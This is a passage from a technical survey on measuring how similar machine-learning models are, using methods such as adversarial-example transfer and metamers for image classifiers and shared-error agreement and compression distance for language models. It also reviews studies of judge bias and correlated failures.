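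Farmahinifarahani and Lopes collected 56,355 classifiers from GitHub and made 1,037 comparisons between some of them and reference models of their own. They used real test data to label each classifier as similar if it was over 65% accurate on the reference model's task, and as different if it was under 50% accurate. The rank correlation agreed with these labels 94% of the time. However, 336 of the 562 matches it found came from a small dataset that describes iris flowers with four numbers each, and random values cover the possible combinations of four numbers far more thoroughly than they cover the possible images.

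The method failed when the networks had substantially different architectures. One reference model was a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits, and nearly all the classifiers compared with it were not convolutional. Forty-one of them also recognised handwritten digits, but the rank correlation identified none of these. Counting how often two models chose the same label identified 12 of the 41, but this needed specially balanced inputs, because a model can give static one label far more often than any other, as one digit classifier did with "5".

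A further test with 14 networks had similar results. The networks stayed similar after retraining from new starting weights, adding layers, or training on only half the data, but not after a switch to a convolutional design. Underspecification probably explains this. Training on digits does little to determine how a network responds to static, so its architecture has a large influence. A high score is therefore good evidence that two models do the same task and have a similar design, but a low score is weak evidence that they differ on real pictures. Even a perfect result in this study would not separate classifiers A, B and C, since all three tell cows from camels.

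### Adversarial examples as a measure

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change computed to alter a model's answer. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Such inputs lie close to a model's decision boundary, where two models that agree on ordinary pictures may differ. Researchers can compare how far each model's output moves, or count how often a change that alters one model's answer also alters the other's.

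The first approach is the basis of a method by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *ModelDiff*. They start with ordinary images $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and make an altered version $x'_i$ of each, choosing alterations that move one model's outputs a long way and in varied directions. They then run both models on every pair and record how far each model's output moves. The result is a *decision distance vector*, with entries

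$$v_i = 1 - \frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(x'_i)}{\|f(x_i)\|\,\|f(x'_i)\|},$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's list of output scores. An entry of 0 means that the proportions among the scores did not change. The similarity of models $f$ and $g$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{sim}(f,g) = \frac{v^f \cdot v^g}{\|v^f\|\,\|v^g\|}.$$

Each distance is between two outputs of the same model, so the method also works on models with different labels, such as a flower classifier and a dog classifier. It usually needs the gradients of one model to compute the alterations, but only the outputs of the other.

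Suppose there are three pairs of images. Model 1 has the vector (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and model 2 has (0.3, 0.8, 0.5). The similarity is

$$\frac{0.06+0.72+0.20}{\sqrt{1.01}\times\sqrt{0.98}} \approx 0.985.$$

Model 3 has the vector (0.9, 0.3, 0.8). It reacts strongly where model 1 reacts weakly and vice versa, yet its similarity with model 1 is still 0.62. If we first subtract each vector's average, which turns the cosine into an ordinary correlation, the two scores become 0.99 and −0.99. The uncorrected score can't fall below 0 when all the distances are positive, and two long vectors of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75.

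The score therefore needs a baseline. Li and colleagues collect or train several models that do a similar job but are unrelated to the target model, and score each against the target. The highest score becomes the threshold. This threshold takes the place of the chance correction in kappa, but it depends on which unrelated models are in the collection.

In a test on 144 pairs where one model derived from the other, 132 (91.7%) scored higher than all 71 of their unrelated comparison pairs. The method succeeded every time the new model came from fine-tuning, pruning, compressing or closely imitating the old one. All 12 failures were models with a different architecture that had learned only from the old model's outputs, even though such training aims directly at functional similarity. A high score seems to show that two models have inherited the same decision boundary, but models with a low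 score may still answer ordinary inputs similarly. *ModelGiF Gradient Fields for Model Functional Distance* (2023) attributes the weakness to the small number of reference points, while Li and colleagues argue that stealing a model this way is almost the same as training a new one.

When neither model's gradients are available, Li and colleagues alter one randomly chosen position in an image at a time and keep the changes that help. The method was 70 to 80% accurate after 20,000 to 60,000 steps. Further steps lowered its accuracy because the altered images began to fool unrelated models too.

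### Counting how often the changes transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, took the second approach. For every image that models $A$ and $B$ both classify correctly, they compute one altered version $x_A$ that should fool $A$ and another, $x_B$, that should fool $B$. They then swap the images and count the errors:

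$$\text{SAT}(A,B) = \log \max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\; \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}} \Big(\mathbb{1}[A(x_B)\neq y] + \mathbb{1}[B(x_A)\neq y]\Big)\right\}$$

Here $X_{AB}$ is the set of images, $y$ is the correct label, and $\varepsilon_s$ is a small number that avoids taking the logarithm of 0. The quantity inside the logarithm is the percentage of swapped images that cause an error. If they all do, the score is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. The full calculation needs the gradients of both models, but testing the transfer in one direction needs gradients from one model and only labels from the other.

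Hwang and colleagues compared 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%, using 5,000 images and changing each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. They also compared models with the same architecture. The table adds the error rate that corresponds to each average score:

| What differs | ResNet-50 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
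| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across all 69 architectures, the average was 2.73, or 15%. The basic type of architecture, such as convolutional network or transformer, had the largest influence. The design of the first layer, which takes in the pixels, mattered about as much as components such as the activation function.

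The score was stable when a stronger attack replaced the standard one, with a correlation of 0.98 between the new and original scores on eight representative models. Pairs of models with higher scores also tended to misclassify more of the same unaltered images. Combining two models reduced errors somewhat more when their score was low, but the correlation was only −0.32. For groups of five, drawing each model from a different cluster reduced errors by 14.11%, compared with 14.01% for models chosen at random.

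A model trained to resist adversarial changes can have a low score even with an exact copy of itself. If an attack fools the model only 40% of the time, that score is $\log 40$, or 3.7, which is lower than the average score between ordinary ResNet-50s with different starting weights. Comparisons involving such models should therefore list each model's score with itself next to its score with the other model.

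### Comparing which parts of a picture matter

Zest, introduced in *A Zest of LIME* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2022), compares two models through simple approximations of them. It builds these with LIME, an older technique for explaining individual predictions. Zest divides each reference image into patches, makes many copies with different patches altered, and records the model's output on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which patches are intact. The linear model's weights show how much each patch matters. Zest joins these weights from all the reference images into one list per model and measures the cosine distance between the two lists.

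If we ran Zest on the cows and camels, A and B would have large weights on patches of grass and sand, while C would have large weights on the animals. Looking at these weights would lead us to suspect the background, even if we hadn't before. A small distance between two models means that the same regions affect their outputs in the same direction. The models could still respond to different features of a region, for example one to the colour of the grass and the other to its texture.

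Zest needs only black-box access, but the model must return probabilities and answer many queries. *Bad Citrus* (Severi, Pearce and Oprea, 2022) used the default of 128 reference images with 1,000 altered copies each, or 128,000 queries per model. Running that many queries takes little compute for a small classifier on one's own computer, but may be expensive on a commercial service. The paper found that adversarial examples usually transferred more often between models that Zest placed closer together.

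### Inputs built for disagreement

Another option is to build inputs on which two particular models give different answers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) called these *controversial stimuli* in a paper of that name. To set A against C, a researcher could start from random pixels and adjust them to increase

$$\min\big\{p_A(\text{cow}),\; 1-p_A(\text{camel}),\; p_C(\text{camel}),\; 1-p_C(\text{cow})\big\}.$$

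The minimum is high only if A is confident that the picture shows a cow and C is confident that it shows a camel. With luck, the result would be a camel-like shape on a green background, which would immediately show a person what the models disagree about. The usual method needs both models' gradients. A search that uses only outputs is possible but takes many more queries.

Golan and colleagues used such pictures to decide which of several networks best predicted human judgments of handwritten digits and small photographs. The networks that did best had learned what the images look like as well as how to label them, but none of the networks fully accounted for people's judgments.

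Two networks with even slightly different boundaries will disagree somewhere, so the existence of a controversial input is rarely surprising. The distance the search has to move from an ordinary picture is more informative, as is whether the pictures it finds have something in common. If many of them show camel shapes on green backgrounds, that would justify a background swap, but patches of unrelated static would not suggest any particular cue. If the search finds nothing, the models may be alike, or the search may be weak. Running the same search on a pair of models known to differ can check whether it is able to find disagreements.

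### Inputs that look the same to one model

The opposite strategy is to change a picture as much as possible without changing how one model responds to it. In research on colour vision, *metamers* are physically different lights that look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, built metamers for networks that process images and sounds. They started with noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural image or sound. Building a metamer requires access to the first model's internals, but it can then be tested on a second model using only that model's outputs.

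A metamer is a strong test because it changes many features that a model ignores at the same time. Suppose models A, B and C all answer "cow" for a photograph of a cow on grass. This agreement is only weak evidence that they use the same information. A relies on the background, so a metamer built for A from this photograph has to keep whatever A uses in the grass, but the cow may become noise. If B still answers "cow", then the information A uses is enough for B as well. C relies on the animal, so its answer will probably change. Swapping the background could also separate the models, but someone would first have to think of testing backgrounds.

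The result of the test can depend on which model the metamers are built for. If a classifier D answers "cow" when it detects either grass or a cow's shape, it will pass on A's metamers, since they keep the grass. A metamer built for D from a photograph with both cues should preserve both, so A will pass too. But a metamer built for D from a photograph of a cow on sand would keep the shape and need not keep the cow's surroundings intact, so A and D could differ on it. The test therefore needs to be run in both directions and with more than one kind of starting photograph.

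Feather and colleagues found that people often could not recognise metamers from a network's late layers, and other networks often failed to recognise them too. The metamers that other networks recognised best were generally also the ones that people recognised best. This suggests that each network ignores some things that other networks doing the same task do not. But metamers can look very unlike natural pictures, so a second model may fail to recognise one because it is strange, even if both models rely on the same features. Agreement on a metamer is therefore stronger evidence that two models share features than disagreement is that they differ.

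Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) turned this into a score for *shared invariance* in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They build a set of images $X'$ that model 1 represents in nearly the same way as the originals $X$, and then measure how similar model 2's activations are on $X$ and $X'$. With black-box access to model 2, one can use the share of images on which its answer stays the same:

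$$s(2 \mid 1) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f_2(x'_i) = f_2(x_i)\big]$$

A high $s(2\mid 1)$ means that changes with little effect on model 1's output also have little effect on model 2's. The score can differ from $s(1\mid 2)$. It needs a baseline, because if model 2 gave the same answer to every input, it would score 1 whatever model 1 was.

### What transfer shows

Two models can share adversarial examples because they rely on the same shortcut, have both learned truly useful features, or have similar designs and training. Hwang and colleagues' results are good evidence for the last explanation. All 69 of their classifiers were trained only on ImageNet, yet adversarial examples transferred far less between architectures than between models with the same architecture. A transfer rate of 60% between two ResNet-50s would be typical of models that differ only in starting weights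 or settings, so it would not point to any particular shortcut. The same rate between a ResNet and a vision transformer would be much more unusual.

The evidence that adversarial changes exploit useful features comes mainly from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). In one experiment, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues slightly altered each training picture so that a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns associated with the new labels in natural pictures. If different networks learn those patterns, changing the patterns will fool all of the networks.

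In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) replied by constructing adversarial examples that hardly transferred between models and from which a new network learned nothing useful. A model can therefore also have weaknesses that other models don't share, so adversarial examples that transfer between two models are better evidence of shared features than the fact that both models are vulnerable.

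However, a feature can be both useful and a shortcut. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on photographs from the same source as the training data, where a shortcut would also be useful. A transfer rate doesn't show whether a feature would still help once its association with the label broke, as when a cow appears on a beach.

In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) looked at many convolutional networks to see whether attacks transfer better between those with similar internal activations. For some types of attack, a decision tree predicted transfer rates with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied considerably between subsets of the data. The networks' average similarity scores were bunched between 0.32 and 0.57, which makes any relationship harder to detect. More complex networks were more vulnerable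 to some transferred attacks, so a high transfer rate can result from a vulnerable target as well as from similarity between the networks.

Restricting where the changes go can make transfer more specific. A researcher could compute one set of changes that fools A by altering only the background and another that does so by altering only the animal, then try both sets on B and C. If the background changes transferred to B but not C, and B and C were equally easy to fool with changes computed for themselves, the most likely explanation would be that A and B both rely on backgrounds. The researcher could then swap in real backgrounds to test whether that reliance causes errors on pictures a person would find easy.

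## Comparing language models

A language model usually picks each word at random according to its own probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently on two occasions, whereas an image classifier normally gives the same label every time it sees the same picture. If two language models disagree on a question, their answers may differ no more than repeated answers from either model would.

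### What changes when the output is text

Suppose a model answers A on 70% of its attempts at a question and B on the other 30%. If you ask it twice, the answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A perfect copy, with the same probabilities, would also match the model only 58% of the time. You can estimate this baseline by asking each model the question several times and comparing its attempts with one another, without pairing any attempt with itself. If four of five attempts give A and one gives B, the 20 pairings of different attempts give an agreement of 0.60, while including self-pairings raises it to 17/25, or 0.68. Turning off the randomness removes this variation but makes a model that is split 51 to 49 look certain.

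The order of the options also affects models' answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tested GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 48 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Each model answered every question 50 times in each of three option orders, the original and two shuffled ones. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of its content, although D was correct on a quarter of the questions in the original order.

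A preference for certain answer positions can make unrelated models seem alike. Two models that always pick the third of four options, regardless of content, agree on every question, even if we shuffle the options the same way for both. If each model gets its own random order, they pick the same content only a quarter of the time. It therefore helps to compare answers that the two models gave under different orders.

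The method used to read a model's answer can change the result. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open models the same 3,679 questions under 26 settings, which varied the option order, the prompt format and the scoring method. One scoring method reads the answer from the text the model writes, and another takes the option the model gives the highest probability. Gemma4-31b's accuracy ranged from 31% to 89% depending on the setting. On average, changing the scoring method made more correct answers wrong than changing the format or the order did.

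Free text has no fixed list of answers, so an evaluator must decide whether "$5" and "five dollars" count as the same answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity to wording came from rigid answer matching and from scoring by probability. The models' results varied much less when another language model judged the answers.

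Companies often do not disclose what they trained a model on, or whether it learned from another model's outputs. They can also change the model behind an interface. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* could not determine which versions of GPT-4.1 its 53 runners had used, and had to repeat part of the study with a recorded version.

### A procedure for multiple-choice tests

1. Choose questions that both models sometimes miss. Record the model versions, the date, the instructions and the settings.
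2. Ask each model every question several times, under several option orders.
3. Translate the letters back into the content of the options. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately, or two models that both ignore the required format will seem to share mistakes.
4. Treat the share of attempts that went to each option as its probability and calculate CAPA, pairing answers from different orders. Also report how often both models were wrong and how often they then gave the same answer.
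5. Score each model against itself in the same way, using separate attempts. This shows roughly how high the score could go.
6. Compare the result with the scores of other pairs on the same questions, and resample the questions to get an interval.
7. Read the questions on which both models kept giving the same wrong answer, and have someone check the key.

### A procedure for open answers

1. If the task has a short answer that can be checked, ask for it on a separate line, standardise its format, and continue as for a multiple-choice test. Two unrelated models will rarely give the same wrong number by chance.
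2. Otherwise, collect many responses to each prompt from each model.
3. Decide whether the question is about conclusions, meaning or wording. For conclusions, people or a third model can judge whether two responses agree, without knowing who wrote them. For meaning, a common choice is to turn each response into a list of numbers (an *embedding*) and compare the lists. Compression can compare wording.
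4. Score pairs of responses to the same prompt, both between the models and within each model.
5. Score responses to different prompts too. If these are nearly as similar, the measure is mostly picking up general habits of style.
6. Average over prompts, then resample the prompts to get an interval.

The third step is the hardest. Goel and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions because they thought measures of free text were still too sensitive to style, and most large comparisons so far have done the same.

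### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues used the published answers of 130 models to two difficult tests, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. The answers came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer, since one model might have learned from the other or both might have started from the same weights.

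More accurate models had clearly higher average similarity, on both tests and within individual subjects. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. CAPA adjusts for accuracy, so the trend is not simply due to better models sharing more correct answers.

Question difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation for the similarity between models. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a major cause. But Jo and colleagues later found that fully adjusting for question difficulty removed most of the similarity in two other collections of models. Excluding pairs from the same developer also does not rule out that models from different companies learned from the same third model.

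In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues tested whether language models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro that made sense without their options, and 39 models answered each one twice, once with the options and once in free text. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each judge's CAPA with each model. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted more answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, than from Llama-3.1-70B (71% to 67%), although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

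Across all nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84. Accuracy explained much of this correlation, since the more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. Adjusted for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

A judge could produce this result without preferring familiar answers, if it solves each question itself and accepts the answers that match its own. Model 1 from the earlier example, which is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, would accept 805 of model 2's answers: 760 that are right and 45 that repeat its own mistakes. If the two models never made the same mistake, it would accept only 760. Shared mistakes probably explain much of what Goel and colleagues found, though their design cannot separate this effect from a preference for a familiar style.

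Similarity also mattered when one model trained another. In 180 training runs, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels produced by small ones. The larger model gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had been less alike before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

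Kim and colleagues took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched, so correct answers cannot raise the score.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both err | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if models guess evenly among wrong options | 12.7% | 33.3% |
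| Pairs above that baseline | 100% | 97.5% |

The baseline is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. It is too low on both leaderboards because nearly all models are prone to choosing certain wrong options. The averages therefore overstate how much two models have in common, but the differences between pairs are still informative.

Kim and colleagues used regressions to find which traits went with higher agreement between models. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Accuracy had a separate effect, with two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreeing about 5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Helm, the same difference in accuracy went with about 13.5 more points of agreement, while a shared developer added only 2.2. The Helm regression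 could not include architecture because developers there often do not disclose it.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 stand out on Helm. Both missed about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, differing on about four of roughly 3,100 shared errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT disagreed more than this even though they had the same training data, so a common origin seems much more likely than coincidence, though the answers can't show what kind of origin it was.

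Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would get an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of these applicants may have suited the job poorly by any standard, so the figure does not measure unfair exclusion. It does show that the models' ratings are far from independent.

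### Predicting shared failures from ordinary writing

Tieman and Markou tested whether the way models write in ordinary conversation predicts which of them will fail together on exams. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, or 190,000 responses in all. To compare two responses $x$ and $y$, they used the *normalised compression distance*:

$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

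Here $C(x)$ is the compressed length of $x$, and $C(xy)$ is the length of the two responses compressed together. Suppose $x$ compresses to 400 bytes and $y$ to 500. If they share no patterns, the pair needs 900 bytes and the distance is (900 − 400)/500 = 1. If the compression program can reuse patterns from $x$ to compress $y$, the pair might need only 700 bytes, and the distance falls to 0.6.

Two responses can also compress well together only because they use the same characters in similar proportions. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times, which keeps the characters but destroys their order, and measured the distances again. For each prompt, they then fitted a line predicting the real distances from the shuffled ones across all 703 pairs of models. Their final measure is the average amount by which a pair's real distance exceeds the prediction.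 Two pairs with almost equal raw distances, 0.675 and 0.678, scored −0.047 and +0.013. The first pair's negative score means that the two models order their text more similarly than would be predicted from their characters alone.

For the exams, the 38 models answered questions from ten benchmarks. Tieman and Markou scored each pair of models on the wrong answers they shared, using their baseline to account for wrong options that other models also tended to choose.

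Pairs of models that wrote less alike tended to share fewer failures. The partial rank correlation between writing distance and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after adjusting for the pair's average accuracy, the gap between their accuracies, and the difference in meaning between their responses, as measured by embeddings. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks and strongest on Humanity's Last Exam (−0.452) and GPQA Diamond (−0.340), but the intervals for individual benchmarks excluded zero in only four cases.

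The effect is modest, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks that remains after the adjustments. The average corrected score for shared failure fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 among those with the least similar. The score showed no such decline with difference in meaning.

The result also depends on the adjustments. Without the adjustment for meaning, the correlation was −0.148. With neither that adjustment nor the byte-shuffling correction, it changed sign to +0.101, so models with *larger* raw distances shared slightly more failures. Tieman and Markou had a good reason to remove the effect of character frequencies, but they also cite the change of sign as a reason to prefer the corrected measure. Since the outcome helped to justify the measure, a test on a new set of models would be very useful.

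Tieman and Markou call what they measure "inferred generative-process diversity". The *generative process* is everything that turns a prompt into a response in the version of a model that people can use: its weights, its later training, any hidden instructions, and the way the system picks words. They state that their measure does not recover the computation inside the network. Two models could solve a physics problem by the same steps and still score as distant because one writes in short headed lists and the other in long paragraphs. A model trained to imitate another's style might score as close to it but reason differently.

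The correlation also does not show that similar writing causes shared failures. The main analysis does not adjust for who developed the models, and models derived from the same earlier model would probably be similar in both their writing and their failures. The measure may still be useful for choosing models that are less likely to fail together, because that only requires a correlation.

### Shared confident errors on science questions

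*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tested whether agreement between models from different companies counts as independent confirmation by comparing GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA Diamond questions. The expected rates below come from shuffling the wrong answers across questions, which preserves each model's preference for particular answer letters.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected | p-value |
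|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The models kept repeating these errors. On the shared mistakes, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer on about 85% of attempts and the Claude models on about 78%. Repetition was a poor sign of accuracy. In the main study, when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer on at least 80% of its attempts at a GPQA question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

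The shuffling rules out a shared bias toward particular letters, but it treats all questions alike. If a question has one especially plausible wrong option or an incorrect answer key, the models will agree for that reason alone. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, and the study found that a minority of GPQA items looked ambiguous or mislabelled. The three comparisons also use the same GPT-4.1 answers, so they are not independent. The overlap looks real, but the sample is too small to show whether the models or the questions cause it.

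### Models that agree with each other more than with people

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, gave three models 100 excerpts from online mathematics lessons, each showing a student who had answered wrongly or failed to finish, and asked them to identify the cause. The models could choose among five kinds of difficulty, such as a calculation slip or a gap in understanding, or mark the excerpt as not containing enough information.

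GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 agreed well with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.755 to 0.781), but less well with the final human labels (0.524 to 0.597). Voting among the three did not help (0.568), because they tended to err in the same direction. Their most common mistake, whatever the true category, was to diagnose a "conceptual gap". They did so for 61% of the cases that people labelled as slips and 35% of those where people found too little information to judge.

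This is good evidence against treating a consensus of models as proof, but weaker evidence that the models resemble one another in general. All three received the same detailed instructions and the same 17 worked examples, which could have pushed them towards the same category. Also, each person labelled an excerpt once, while each model's label was the majority of three attempts. Taking the majority removes some random variation, which by itself would make the models look more consistent than people.

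The human labels are also an uncertain standard. The two raters had a kappa of only 0.588 before discussing their disagreements, about the same as the models had with the final labels. The models' shared tendency to favor one category is therefore more informative than the difference between the kappas. Repeating the test with different examples for each model would show how much of this tendency comes from the instructions.

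### How much correlation comes from the outcome

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act almost as a single forecaster.

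But every error on a question contains the same outcome. If a surprising event happens, all the forecasts are too low together, even if the forecasters have nothing in common. Consider two random-number generators that produce forecasts evenly spread between 0 and 1, for events that happen half the time. The variance of the outcomes is 1/4 and the variance of each set of forecasts is 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

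$$\frac{\text{Var}(o)}{\text{Var}(o)+\text{Var}(p)} = \frac{1/4}{1/4+1/12} = 0.75.$$

Two unconnected generators would therefore come close to Spiro's figure. Similarly, if two forecasters both knew the true probability of every event, their errors would be identical and the correlation would be 1, even though neither was biased.

Spiro's numbers give a rough estimate for the real models. The variance of their errors was about 0.16. The human forecasters on Metaculus, the site that supplied the questions, had an average squared error of 0.084. If that is the unpredictable part of the outcomes, and the models' other errors were independent, the correlation between the models' errors would be 0.084/0.16, or about 0.5. The shared outcome could therefore account for roughly two thirds of the 0.77 correlation. The true share may be higher, since the human forecasters may have had later information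 than the models used, or lower, since the human forecasts were not perfect. An unpredictable part of about 0.125 would explain the entire correlation.

Spiro compares the correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 reported for people, but the human figures come from other research. The comparison would need individual human forecasts on the same 568 questions. A simpler remedy is to correlate the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not, and to adjust for the human forecast so that knowledge everyone has does not count as shared error.

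All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias. Chance is unlikely to produce an average error that large over 568 questions.

### Giving several models the same altered prompts

Perturbing prompts could help to separate these explanations, as it did for pictures. Many experiments alter prompts and many test several models, but most report how much each model's accuracy fell, and very few compare the changes item by item across models. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), for example, found that paraphrasing school science questions lowered the accuracy of two models by 6 to 10 percentage points each. The two models may have failed on the same questions or on largely different ones.

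Averages can even hide the changes completely. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool that makes small edits a user might make by accident. One type of edit, involving easily confused words, changed about fifty of each model's answers but left accuracy almost unchanged, because about as many answers became correct as became incorrect.

The closest study to an item-by-item comparison alters images instead of wording. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave four models science questions with images and made the images slightly brighter or darker, with 15 variations of each. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 9.6% of the questions, Claude Opus 4.8 on 21.7%, Qwen3-VL-8B on 47.6% and Gemma-3-12B on 62.4%. Qwen also changed its answer on 31 of the 41 questions where GPT-5.5 did, compared with about 20 expected if the two were unrelated. The odds that Claude changed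 its answer were about five times higher on questions where Qwen did.

So these models share some weak points, but the comparison does not adjust for question difficulty. When several models are unsure about a question, a very small perturbation may change any of their answers. The comparison also counts only which questions were affected, even though models that switch to the same wrong answer have more in common than models that switch to different ones.

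*On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) suggests the opposite for text. It tested whether seven models could tell if an item belonged to a short list, using many different wordings of the question. The researchers expected the models to have trouble with the same wordings. Instead, few wordings worked perfectly for all seven models, and many did so for only one or two. However, a single error disqualifies a wording, so accurate models that made a few random errors would also look different from one another.

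Parupudi's public data would allow a much better test, because they record whether each of the 12 models answered each question correctly under each of the 26 settings. Parupudi used them to study rankings and did not correlate the models' changes. Such a comparison would be more informative one setting at a time, because on average 85% of questions changed between right and wrong somewhere across the 26 settings. Knowing only that a question changed for two models is therefore little evidence that they are alike. The data also don't include which wrong answer a model gave.

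*Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which changed names and number formats in 677 mathematics problems, counts an answer as changed only if it goes from right to wrong. An originally wrong answer therefore can never count as changed, so two models should be compared on the problems that both originally solved. Researchers also have to repeat the unaltered prompt to measure how often answers change without a perturbation. If a model changes 8% of its answers when asked the same thing again and 14% after a paraphrase, the paraphrase accounts for only about 6 of those 14 percentage points.

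The required answer format can also change how much a perturbation affects a model. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), seven models had to answer in a single token (a word or part of one). When they could answer freely, the same perturbations had smaller effects, most of them not statistically significant. If several models' answers change together under a strict format, the models may share only a difficulty with that format.

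### Why language models share mistakes

| Cause | What we would expect to see | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions | Strong models agree on a "wrong" answer that experts also prefer | Have experts answer without seeing the key |
| Shared training data | Models repeat the same false claim in any wording or option order | Look for the claim in public text, and test topics it does not cover |
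| Distillation (training on another model's outputs) | Two models are far more alike than either is to the rest, even in odd mistakes | Correct for the wrong answers of the other models |
| A shared shortcut | Mistakes on unrelated questions follow the same cue | Change the cue and see whether both models change their answers |

Faulty questions are the easiest cause to check. They distort comparisons between strong models most, so they could partly explain why both Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more similar. They are unlikely to explain all of it, since many of those models had error rates far above the usual rate of bad labels.

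Faulty questions also can't easily explain why models with the same developer or architecture agree more than others of similar accuracy, because every model answered the same questions. Something in how the models were built must contribute. Shared training data and distillation could both explain this, but they are hard to tell apart because companies are secretive. Distillation is also a way of sharing data, since a distilled model learns from text that another model wrote. A pair as unusual as text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 is the clearest sign of distillation or shared starting weights.

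A shared shortcut can arise from any training the models have in common, so finding one would not rule out the other causes. Direct evidence is scarce because it requires changing a specific cue and comparing how several models respond. In one excerpt from the tutoring study, the recording cut out before the student finished a calculation, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap. A researcher could test for such a shortcut by cutting off a few hundred other answers in the same way, including answers that had been going well, and counting how often each model gives that diagnosis.

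## Testing for a shared shortcut with reference models

Suppose a researcher cuts students' answers off partway through, and two language models diagnose a conceptual gap in nearly all of them. Both models may be using the same shortcut, treating an unfinished answer as a sign of misunderstanding. Or "conceptual gap" may be each model's default diagnosis when it has little information. To choose between these explanations, the researcher needs to know how models with and without the shortcut would respond to the same inputs.

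### From shared mistakes to shared mechanisms

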